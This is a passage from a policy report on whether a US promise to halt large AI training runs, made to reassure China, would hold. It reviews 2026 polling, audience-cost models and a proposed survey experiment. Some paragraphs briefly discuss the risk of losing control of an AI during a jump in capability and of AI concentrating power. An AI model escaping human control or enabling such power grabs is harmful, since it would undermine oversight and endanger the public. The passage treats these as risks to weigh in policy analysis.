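Other polls show the same difference. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute (2025), another campaign group, found that just under two thirds favored an immediate pause. Yet CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. Safety standards are more popular than any of these pauses. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported requiring companies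 to meet independent standards even if that slowed them down.

Many people who tell a pollster they support a pause would therefore probably accept a weaker policy. A president who ended a halt on training but introduced strict safety tests might keep most of these people's support, which is a reason to expect the substitution strategy described earlier to work well for AI.

### The wish to stay ahead

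Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 43 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI. Another 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans cared more than Democrats (54 versus 34 percent), and people aged 65 or older cared more than those under 30 (56 versus 26 percent).

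An earlier survey seems to show much stronger feelings. In spring 2025 the research organization RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was that the United States "be the world leader in AI development and use". *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (RAND, 2025) reports that 72 percent gave a rating of 6 or more, and 37 percent gave a 10. RAND funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts, so it had no obvious stake in the answer. Most of the gap between the two surveys comes from which answers are counted, since Pew's total rises to 77 percent if "somewhat important" is included.

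A March 2026 poll suggests that voters care more about AI safeguards than about the race with China. In *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Jones (2026) reports in Semafor that AI guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the belief that America should lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the poll, had an interest in the result because it represents actors, musicians and writers whose jobs AI threatens.

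AP-NORC, which does not have that interest, found a similar ranking of priorities. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Most people want both AI restraint and an American advantage, so ranking the two goals does not show what people would do if they had to choose. The June survey, reported in full in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), asked about the main goal of AI policy. Seventy-one percent chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage," and 17 percent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. In the same sample, 82 percent wanted companies to wait until they could control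 smarter-than-human AI, so at least 53 percent must have both chosen strategic advantage and wanted companies to wait.

Few voters think the United States is ahead in AI. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and 18 percent thought the two were about equal. A third were not sure. Finke, however, cites a seven-month American lead. A voter who believed China was ahead might think a halt would keep the United States in second place, and see a secret American training run as an attempt to catch up.

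### Choosing between safety and the lead

In an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen, but more of them supported stricter rules than opposed them. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of China.

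A Politico poll from September 2026 found less agreement. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports that 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

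The wording may explain much of the difference. Stricter rules need not slow companies down much, so a voter can support them and still hope that American companies stay ahead. Politico's question made slowing down part of the choice. Halting large training runs would also slow companies down, so Politico's more divided result is probably the better guide to how voters would see a halt.

Voters may also change their minds when reminded of China. In a poll from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project asked people about the pace of AI development, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, but half still preferred limits. A president who had just ended a halt would make the argument about China in every speech, but opponents would answer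 it, and the poll's respondents heard no rebuttal.

An AI Policy Institute poll from June 2024, reported by TIME, came closest to asking about a decisive strategic advantage. Half of voters wanted the United States to restrain all countries from building powerful AI, and 23 percent wanted it to race for a decisive advantage. The result is encouraging for a promise of restraint, but the choice was hypothetical and the sponsor favored caution. Respondents who rejected a race also did not know how it would end, whereas the president in the example would be offering a lead that advisers considered almost certain.

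### Support for an agreement

The June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute also asked about "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI". Respondents first read an argument for the idea and one against it. The argument against was that such agreements could "slow down progress while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Of those surveyed, 55 percent supported the idea and 26 percent opposed it.

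That question described cooperation with allies while China stayed outside. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an older experiment, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2019, that dealt with China directly. On average, Americans weakly agreed that, to avoid an AI arms race, the United States should make a serious effort to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this "requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". They also weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China. The correlation between people's answers to the two questions was close to zero (−0.05).

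Some respondents first read a short article that argued for staying ahead, warned of a catastrophic war, or appealed to common humanity. Only the warning of war clearly changed opinions, by reducing support for military investment. The experiment shows that Americans wanted both cooperation and strength well before AI became a major political issue, but it is too old to show what they think now.

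Americans are also open to international oversight. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) used RAND's 2025 survey to study whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose a form of oversight, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and companies. People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, so wanting America to lead does not rule out supporting international control, though such a partnership need not include China.

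Trust in China is low. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) reports a May survey in which only 10 percent of adult citizens thought American companies should share AI research with Chinese ones, and 53 percent thought they should not. More people wanted a closer relationship with China than a more distant one (35 versus 15 percent), so this caution is partly about the technology. In the New Majority Project's poll, 4 percent trusted China a great deal to comply. Voters this suspicious would readily believe a president who claimed China had cheated first.

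None of these questions describes a mutual halt with inspections, so support for the president's promise could be higher or lower than the 55 percent support for shared standards. A halt would restrict American companies more than standards would, but it would also restrict China.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Even popular restraint will not bind a president if voters rarely think about it at election time. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported in October 2026 that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But other issues mattered more in the November midterms. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, leaving roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI. NBC's exit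 polls also found that voters were most concerned with economics, according to *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026).

The newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building data centers in their own communities.

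Asking voters to name the single most important issue can understate AI's influence, because a voter who fears losing a job to AI may answer "the economy". But people who worry about their jobs or a nearby data center don't necessarily worry about how much computing power goes into one model. A large training run that the president secretly ordered in an existing data center might not affect either concern.

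Most voters did not yet see the parties as clearly opposed on AI. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Trump. On AI regulation, 24 percent answered "about the same", more than for any other area. By September, 39 percent of adults in AP-NORC's survey trusted neither party to do a good job with AI.

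Weak party attachments on AI could help or hurt a promise of restraint. Voters who don't see AI as a party issue may be less inclined to excuse their own president for breaking it, and Chaudoin's trade experiment suggests that people without firm policy views react more to a broken commitment. But a voter who thinks both parties would handle AI equally badly has little reason to switch parties.

### Why support for restraint is not punishment

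*Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, shows that opinions of a president and of his policy can differ widely. Among Republicans, 73 percent put safety ahead of innovation in AI. Only 40 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, while 77 percent approved of the way he was doing his job, so at least 37 percent approved of him without approving of his AI policy. Many of them were probably unsure about the policy rather than opposed to it, since 42 percent of Republicans had no opinion of it and 18 percent disapproved.

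A poll on AI restraint counts everyone who supports it, including people who care little about it. Suppose 60 of every hundred voters support a halt on AI training, but 35 of those 60 would vote against the president anyway. If one in five of the remaining 25 cares more about AI than about the issues that led them to support the president, ending the halt puts five of every hundred votes at risk.

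These polls also cannot show how much difference a promise makes, because none of them mentions one. If voters would punish any president who ordered the run, American opinion polls could reassure Beijing somewhat even without a pledge. A pledge might still help by setting a definite limit, so that voters who wanted restraint could tell when a president had crossed it.

Policy preferences are a less stable source of restraint than a general dislike of broken promises would be. Voters could become much more hostile to a large training run after a serious AI accident, or demand one after a surprising Chinese breakthrough. Their preferences also differ by party, as these answers from the 2026 surveys show.

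| Share who agreed | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 34% | 54% |
| Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it (AI Policy Institute) | 84% | 83% |
| A temporary ban is better than safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 26% | 18% |
| The US should work with other countries on safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 55% | 49% |

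Democratic and Republican voters agree almost completely that control should come first, but they disagree about how fast to develop AI and how much it matters to lead. A Democratic president who ended a halt would disappoint many Democratic voters. If a Republican president ended one, Republican voters would be more evenly divided, and more of them would welcome an attempt to take the lead. If a Democratic president made the promise and a Republican won the next election, Beijing would have to rely more on voters' dislike of broken promises, because the new president's supporters would care less about the halt itself.

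## Whether voters would punish a broken promise that won a decisive advantage

Most Americans tell pollsters that companies should be able to control AI before making it more powerful, but they answer without knowing how the race will end. If the training run in this report's example succeeded, voters would have to judge the broken promise and the decisive strategic advantage together.

### The condition for keeping the promise

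The president's choice depends on four quantities:

- *d*, the chance that voters discover the breach
- *s*, the share of the blame that remains after the president has explained it
- *c*, the penalty for a breach that voters discover and the president does not explain
- *g*, what the president gains by breaking the promise

If nothing else restrains the president, the promise holds only when

*d* × *s* × *c* > *g*.

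The earlier version of this condition combined *d* and *s* in a single number, *q*. Levy and colleagues provide rough values for *c* and *s*. A president who joined a war after promising to stay out lost 12 points of approval without an explanation and 2 points with one, so about a sixth of the blame survived. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2-point loss runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 6, so the surviving share could be anywhere from zero to three quarters.

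The illustrative table below combines the two measured penalties with assumed chances of discovery and assumed gains. The gain is the extra approval a president would win by taking the lead if there had never been a promise.

| Chance of discovery | Explanation | Expected penalty | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 8 points | Gain of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 12 | Promise holds | Promise holds | Promise fails |
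| 50% | None | 6 | Promise holds | Promise fails | Promise fails |
| 100% | Accepted | 2 | Promise fails | Promise fails | Promise fails |
| 50% | Accepted | 1 | Promise fails | Promise fails | Promise fails |

Once voters accept an explanation, even a gain of 3 points is enough to make breaking the promise worthwhile. With an even chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed 30 points to outweigh a gain of 15. If only a sixth of the blame remained after the explanation, the initial penalty would have to exceed 180 points, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100.

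These figures probably overstate how much the promise would restrain a president. The repeat of the experiment in *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* found no penalty, and approval is only part of what a president would gain. A president who wanted national power for its own sake, or a place in history, might accept a large loss of approval to get either.

A decisive advantage would also change the other quantities. Success would itself serve as an explanation for breaking the promise, which would lower *s*. Using the advantage would reveal it and so raise *d*, but perhaps only once the president no longer needed to hide anything. And if the new system gave the president enough power at home, voters might have no way to impose *c*.

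### How large the penalty would have to be

Patell and Guest study how a rival would respond to a promise about using AI, not building it. In their model, a restrained president would gain nothing by breaking the promise, while an aggressive one would gain a great deal. Only the president knows which kind is in office. China hears the promise and decides whether to attack before the American system is ready. If China holds off, the United States obtains a decisive advantage, and the president decides whether to use it.

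Suppose that each country would lose 4 in a war, and that if the United States used the advantage, an aggressive president would gain 6 and China would lose 20. If the United States gets the advantage but doesn't use it, neither side gains or loses anything.

If breaking the promise carried a penalty of 8, even an aggressive president would take a net loss of 2 by using the advantage, and so would keep the promise. China can work this out, so it has no reason to attack. With a penalty of 5, an aggressive president would still have a net gain of 1 from breaking the promise. China would then attack if it believed there was more than a 20 percent chance that the president was aggressive, because the expected loss from waiting would exceed the loss from war.

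In general, the promise reassures a rival who expects the worst only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the aggressive president's gain. This is the condition above in the most favorable case, where a breach is certain to be discovered and cannot be excused.

The promise works here without revealing anything about the president. An aggressive president is just as willing to make it, because staying silent would bring a war that lowers the president's payoff by 4, while making and keeping the promise wouldn't lower it. Patell and Guest prove that a promise can't separate the two kinds of president under these assumptions.

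They find one exception, when an aggressive president also dreads leaving the advantage unused because China could later build a powerful system of its own. Suppose the president values that outcome at −5 and the penalty for breaking the promise is 12. Breaking the promise would then be worth −6 to the president, keeping it −5, and refusing to promise and fighting at once −4. The aggressive president would refuse, so China could believe anyone who agreed. But this requires a president who would rather go to war with China immediately than make the promise, which is a strange preference for a politician to act on openly.

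The model also casts doubt on whether a president can show sincerity by paying costs in advance. In Fearon's account, a resolute leader can show resolve by spending more than a bluffer would. But in the example above, a restrained president would pay up to 4 to avoid a war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 10, because peace would also let them use the advantage and gain 6. An insincere president would therefore pay any price that a sincere one would. This makes compensating American companies for cancelled training runs weaker evidence of sincerity than it first seemed, at least if China was considering an attack. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion about costs paid in installments, though they allow that voters might be angrier about a broken promise if the country had already spent heavily on it.

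### Why today's penalties may not last

Patell and Guest call one obstacle the power shift problem. A penalty for breaking a promise has to matter even after the United States has gained the advantage, when its circumstances could be very different. A deposit of $100 billion might look trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. The loss of foreign trust might matter less too. Finke notes that reputation is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain.

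They think it is unclear whether American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. They still expect some penalty overall, because even a dominant United States might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant. But they doubt this penalty would be enough by itself to make a promise credible.

The other obstacle is the type shift problem. A restrained president can become aggressive, or an aggressive successor can take office. In the example, China loses 4 if it attacks now and 20 if it waits and such a shift happens before the advantage arrives, so it will wait only if the chance of a shift is at most 20 percent. A presidential election in the meantime could easily push the risk above that, and China might also suspect that the prospect of dominance would corrupt whoever was in office.

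This threshold matters only if the penalty is too small to stop an aggressive president. A penalty of 8 would stop any president in the example, so China would not need to care who won the election. But if the gain from breaking the promise grows faster than the penalty, China has to rely on the president's character, which can change with an election.

Patell and Guest think restraint is more feasible when the rival is uncertain. Suppose China sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States will get one if it is, so the overall chance of an American advantage is one in four. With the same losses as before, China would attack only if it thought the president more than 80 percent likely to use the advantage against it. If China were certain that the United States would get the advantage, the threshold would be 20 percent. A promise that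 lowered China's estimate of the president's likelihood of using the advantage from 90 to 75 percent would therefore prevent an attack in the first case but not in the second.

But this calculation concerns whether China attacks, not whether the president is tempted to break the promise. A promise could prevent an attack for years because China doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, and the president could still break it once advisers reported that it was.

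### Making the promise harder to break

Because penalties may be too small, Patell and Guest also consider ways to add to them or to remove the option of breaking the promise. Congress could strengthen domestic punishment, for example, by requiring a president to consult it before a first strike (an attack designed to prevent or limit retaliation). A president who attacked over its objections would probably face more criticism than one who had never asked.

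Such a law could miss an attack by AI-designed weapons if it were worded like the War Powers Consultation Act, a bill introduced in 2014 that never passed. The bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but such an attack might be over in an hour and involve no soldiers. Covert action is another gap. The president normally has to report it to the congressional intelligence committees, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress. Narrowing that exception would raise *d*, the chance of discovery, because more people with a political reason to object would know.

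Other proposals would not depend on voters. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The chips could stay there indefinitely, unlike a deposit that the bank gradually returns. But a country with a decisive advantage might be able to take them back by force. Another mechanism could automatically cut power to important military data centers if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal had a loosely similar provision that restored United Nations sanctions after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

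The most ambitious proposals are what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival. AI systems might refuse to help with such a threat, or weapons might be unable to fire until an enemy had attacked. China would have to verify that the systems it knew about had these limits and that there were no other systems. The limits would also have to survive when one AI system helped build the next. Developers cannot yet reliably make a model refuse a determined user, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today. They expect several modest measures together to reassure a rival more than any single one.

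### Evidence from disputes over shifting power

Research on past conflicts gives another reason to doubt that audience costs would work here. In *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, Moon and Souva (2016) argue that most tests of audience costs fail to separate disputes caused mainly by information problems from those caused mainly by commitment problems. They found that audience costs made conflict less likely only where commitment problems were not the dominant concern.

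A race for a decisive advantage looks like a commitment problem, so the finding suggests that American audience costs would do little to prevent a conflict over AI. But it does not show that a penalty for breaking a promise of restraint would be useless. In a typical crisis, leaders risk punishment for backing down from a threat. That risk can show that a leader is willing to fight today, but it does not stop the same country from demanding more when it grows stronger. With a promise of AI restraint, the penalty would apply to the later breach itself. In principle, a large enough penalty could ease the commitment problem, and the model above suggests how large it might have to be.

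### How the norm against nuclear weapons fares

Voters' attitudes to nuclear weapons partly show how they react when a widely shared rule stands in the way of a military advantage. The United States has not used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some scholars think a moral taboo is part of the reason. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) used a survey experiment to test how strongly Americans hold to this taboo.

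Respondents read a story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria and American commanders compared a nuclear strike on the site with a conventional one. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the story gave both strikes a 90 percent chance of destroying the target, and about half did when it gave the conventional strike only a 45 percent chance. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

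Sagan and Valentino's follow-up, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, used a scenario with far more deaths. In a ground war, the president could either fight on and lose about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Slightly more than half of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and slightly fewer than half when it would kill two million. In both versions, about six in ten said they would approve if the president used it.

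Those last two answers differ because some people who would not have chosen the nuclear strike would still have supported a president who did. Voters might similarly tell a pollster that they opposed a training run above the limit, then approve of the president who ordered it. Polls taken before a breach could therefore overstate the punishment that would follow.

People's stated reasons for opposing nuclear strikes are also discouraging. According to Press and colleagues, opponents mainly feared setting a precedent that would lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That fear makes sense only if other states can follow the precedent. If an AI advantage were decisive, China could not do the same in return, and the most common reason to respect the rule would disappear.

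The comparison is limited because no president in these scenarios had promised not to use nuclear weapons, so the experiments measured support for a general rule and not the penalty for breaking one's word. The alternatives to using nuclear weapons also included a terrorist bomb or thousands of dead Americans, whereas keeping an AI promise might only mean giving up an opportunity. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that experiments of this kind use invented scenarios without real political stakes or context. In a real case, the president's opponents would argue on television that the decision was wrong.

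Even so, most people rejected the nuclear strike when it offered no military benefit. This suggests that a promise of AI restraint could prevent breaches that gain little, such as a training run slightly above the limit to improve a commercial product. The promise would be less likely to hold as the military gain from breaking it grew.

### Why success might not excuse the breach

Voters could themselves fear a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman see three dangers in a race to superintelligence, and each could make a breach unpopular.

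One danger is that China might attack before the American system was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand what was happening, if the project stayed secret, or if China believed it could still win the race. They consider secrecy unlikely for a project of that size. American voters could therefore object to the broken promise even if they did not care about China, because the president had risked their own lives. Patell and Guest defend restraint on similar grounds, and note that at times during the Cold War the United States shaped its nuclear forces for stability even when this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

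Another danger is losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that control is most likely to fail during the sudden jump in ability needed for a decisive advantage. Voters would therefore have more reason to worry about the AI if the president promised them a bigger advantage from it.

The last danger is that a system that could defeat foreign armies would also give the people who controlled it enormous power over their fellow citizens. A race would encourage them to build it quickly and in secret.

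How much these fears would hurt the president depends on when voters learned of the breach. If a newspaper reported the training run while it was under way, voters would face all three dangers and have no benefits yet to weigh against them. If they learned of it a year after it had succeeded, they would know that China had not attacked and that the system had remained under control. Many would conclude that the risks had been small, even if the country had only been lucky, and they would probably remember the president's decision as more courageous than reckless.

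Most of this disapproval would not be an audience cost, since it would not depend on the promise. The fear of concentrated power is an exception, because breaking the promise is evidence about the president's character. Voters might trust a president with overwhelming power gained openly, but they would have less reason to trust one who had gained it by lying and might also be lying about how they planned to use it.

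A decisive gain could lead some voters to punish the president more for breaking the promise. Voters might care about the lie only as much as they cared about foreign trust if the gain were small, but a decisive gain might make them wonder whether the president would respect the next election. They would then have much more at stake in the president's honesty. This worry would probably be strongest among people who already distrusted the president, and few of them would have supported the president anyway.

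Success seems more likely to reduce the penalty for breaking the promise than to increase it. Presidents can repeatedly point to a visible victory, while the dangers they escaped are hard to picture afterwards. This judgment rests mostly on the nuclear experiments and on the effect of new information in the study by Levy and colleagues, and neither involved a technology that might threaten the voters themselves.

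### Whether elections would still restrain the president

The condition for keeping the promise assumes that voters will be able to punish the president if they want to. In an ordinary democracy, even a great success does not protect a leader for long. British voters removed Winston Churchill's government less than three months after the victory over Germany in 1945.

George H. W. Bush is a closer case, because he had also broken a promise not to do something. In 1988 he told the Republican convention "Read my lips: no new taxes", and in 1990 he agreed to a budget that raised them. After the victory over Iraq in early 1991, Gallup measured his approval at 89 percent. Twenty months later he lost the presidency with 37 percent of the vote. The weak economy probably hurt him more than the broken pledge, which had nothing to do with the military victory. But opponents in both parties used the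 pledge against him in 1992, so winning the war had clearly not ended the criticism. If a president broke a promise of restraint and won an AI race, voters' gratitude might likewise fade while opponents were still attacking the broken promise.

This comparison holds only while the president's power stays within ordinary limits. Rulers normally depend on soldiers, police officers and officials who can refuse an illegal order. If AI systems could do much of these people's work, a president who wanted to cancel or manipulate an election would need fewer people to cooperate.

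Let *e* be the chance that voters can still remove the president, or the president's party, in a fair election. The condition then becomes

*d* × *s* × *e* × *c* > *g*.

If discovery were certain, the president had no excuse and *e* were one half, the 12-point penalty would count for only 6 points. Beijing would have to assume a lower *e*, because the president it feared most would be willing to exploit an advantage over China and might be equally willing to exploit one over American voters. That president would have the highest *g* and the lowest *e*.

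Voters could still impose some of the penalty if an election came before the advantage did. Turning a trained model into new weapons takes time, and Americans elect a new House of Representatives every two years. If the military needed three years to turn the model into a usable advantage, at least one national election would take place first. Voters who knew about the breach could elect a Congress that investigated it, cut off funding or impeached the president. An opposition that won the House would also gain the power to demand documents, which could expose a breach voters didn't know about.

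A long delay before the advantage became decisive would give voters time to punish the breach at an election, but it would also give China time to respond, so the advantage might never become decisive. A sudden advantage might come between elections, so voters would have the best chance of punishing the breaches that threatened China least.

Power might also end up outside the government. If a private company trained the model and kept control of it, voters could remove the president but not the people who held the advantage. A new president might promise to respect China's independence and be unable to keep the promise.

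### An experiment that would test the question

Levy and colleagues ended their story without telling respondents whether the president's decision had worked. An experiment on AI could add the outcome and vary its size. Each respondent would read one of four stories about a US president who secretly orders a very large training run, which a newspaper later reveals. In two, the president had publicly promised not to allow such runs, while in the other two the president had said nothing about them.

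In one story of each pair, the run would put the United States a few months ahead of China. In the other, it would let the United States disable any rival's weapons, including nuclear ones, and experts would expect this advantage to last. All four stories would state that China had trained nothing as large, so that respondents could not assume it had cheated first. The president would give no explanation in any of them. Respondents would then say whether they approved of how the president had handled AI and whether they would vote for the president's party.

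The table shows three patterns of approval that the experiment could find. The small-gain figures repeat the 53 and 41 percent from the experiment on joining a war. All the other numbers are hypothetical.

| Story | Penalty unchanged | Penalty disappears | Penalty grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain, no promise | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Small gain, broken promise | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Decisive gain, no promise | 68% | 68% | 68% |
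| Decisive gain, broken promise | 56% | 68% | 48% |

The difference between the last two rows is the audience cost of a breach that wins a decisive advantage. It would be 12 points in the first pattern, zero in the second and 20 in the third.

Researchers would also need two groups who read about a president who keeps the promise after advisers report what a run would gain. One group would read that the gain would be small, and the other that it would be decisive. Without these groups, the experiment could measure the penalty for breaking the promise but not whether it was large enough to make keeping the promise more popular. If 50 percent approved of a president who gave up a decisive advantage, breaking the promise would raise the president's approval by 6 points in the first pattern and lower it by 2 in the third.

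The number of respondents depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. By convention, they accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. For two groups with approval rates *a* and *b*, the number needed in each is about

7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)².

With approval rates of 53 and 41 percent, this gives 7.85 × 0.491 / 0.0144, or about 270 people per group. That is enough to detect a 12-point penalty within one pair of stories.

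Testing whether a decisive gain removes the penalty takes more people, because the researchers have to compare the penalty with the gain to the penalty without it, and each penalty is a difference between two groups. All four groups contribute random error, so the number needed per group roughly doubles to about 540, or 2,160 people across the four. Adding the two groups who read about a kept promise would bring the total to about 3,240.

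Even with 540 people per group, a study that found no difference would not show that voters ignore the size of the gain, because it could miss a partial effect. If a decisive gain halved the penalty from 12 points to 6, the experiment would need about 2,160 people in each of the four main groups, since detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. If the true penalty for a small breach was only 6 points, about midway between the estimates from the original study and its replication, researchers would need nearly 1,100 people per group just to detect that penalty.

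Some respondents could learn of the training run while its outcome was still unknown, and others only after it had succeeded. Comparing the two groups would show whether success weakens the objection. Questions about war, loss of control and the president's power should come after the approval question so that they don't raise those fears before respondents answer it.

Gelpi and Assaf's objection to the nuclear studies would still apply to this experiment. They addressed it by running an experiment before the 2016 election that used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. Researchers could do the same with what real candidates say about AI in 2028, although respondents' opinions of the candidates would then affect their answers.

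A parallel survey in China could ask people to predict how Americans would answer, much as Takei and colleagues asked Americans to predict a foreign public's reaction to an empty threat. If Americans would punish a breach that won a decisive advantage but Chinese respondents expected them to celebrate it, the prospect of punishment might restrain the president without reassuring Beijing.
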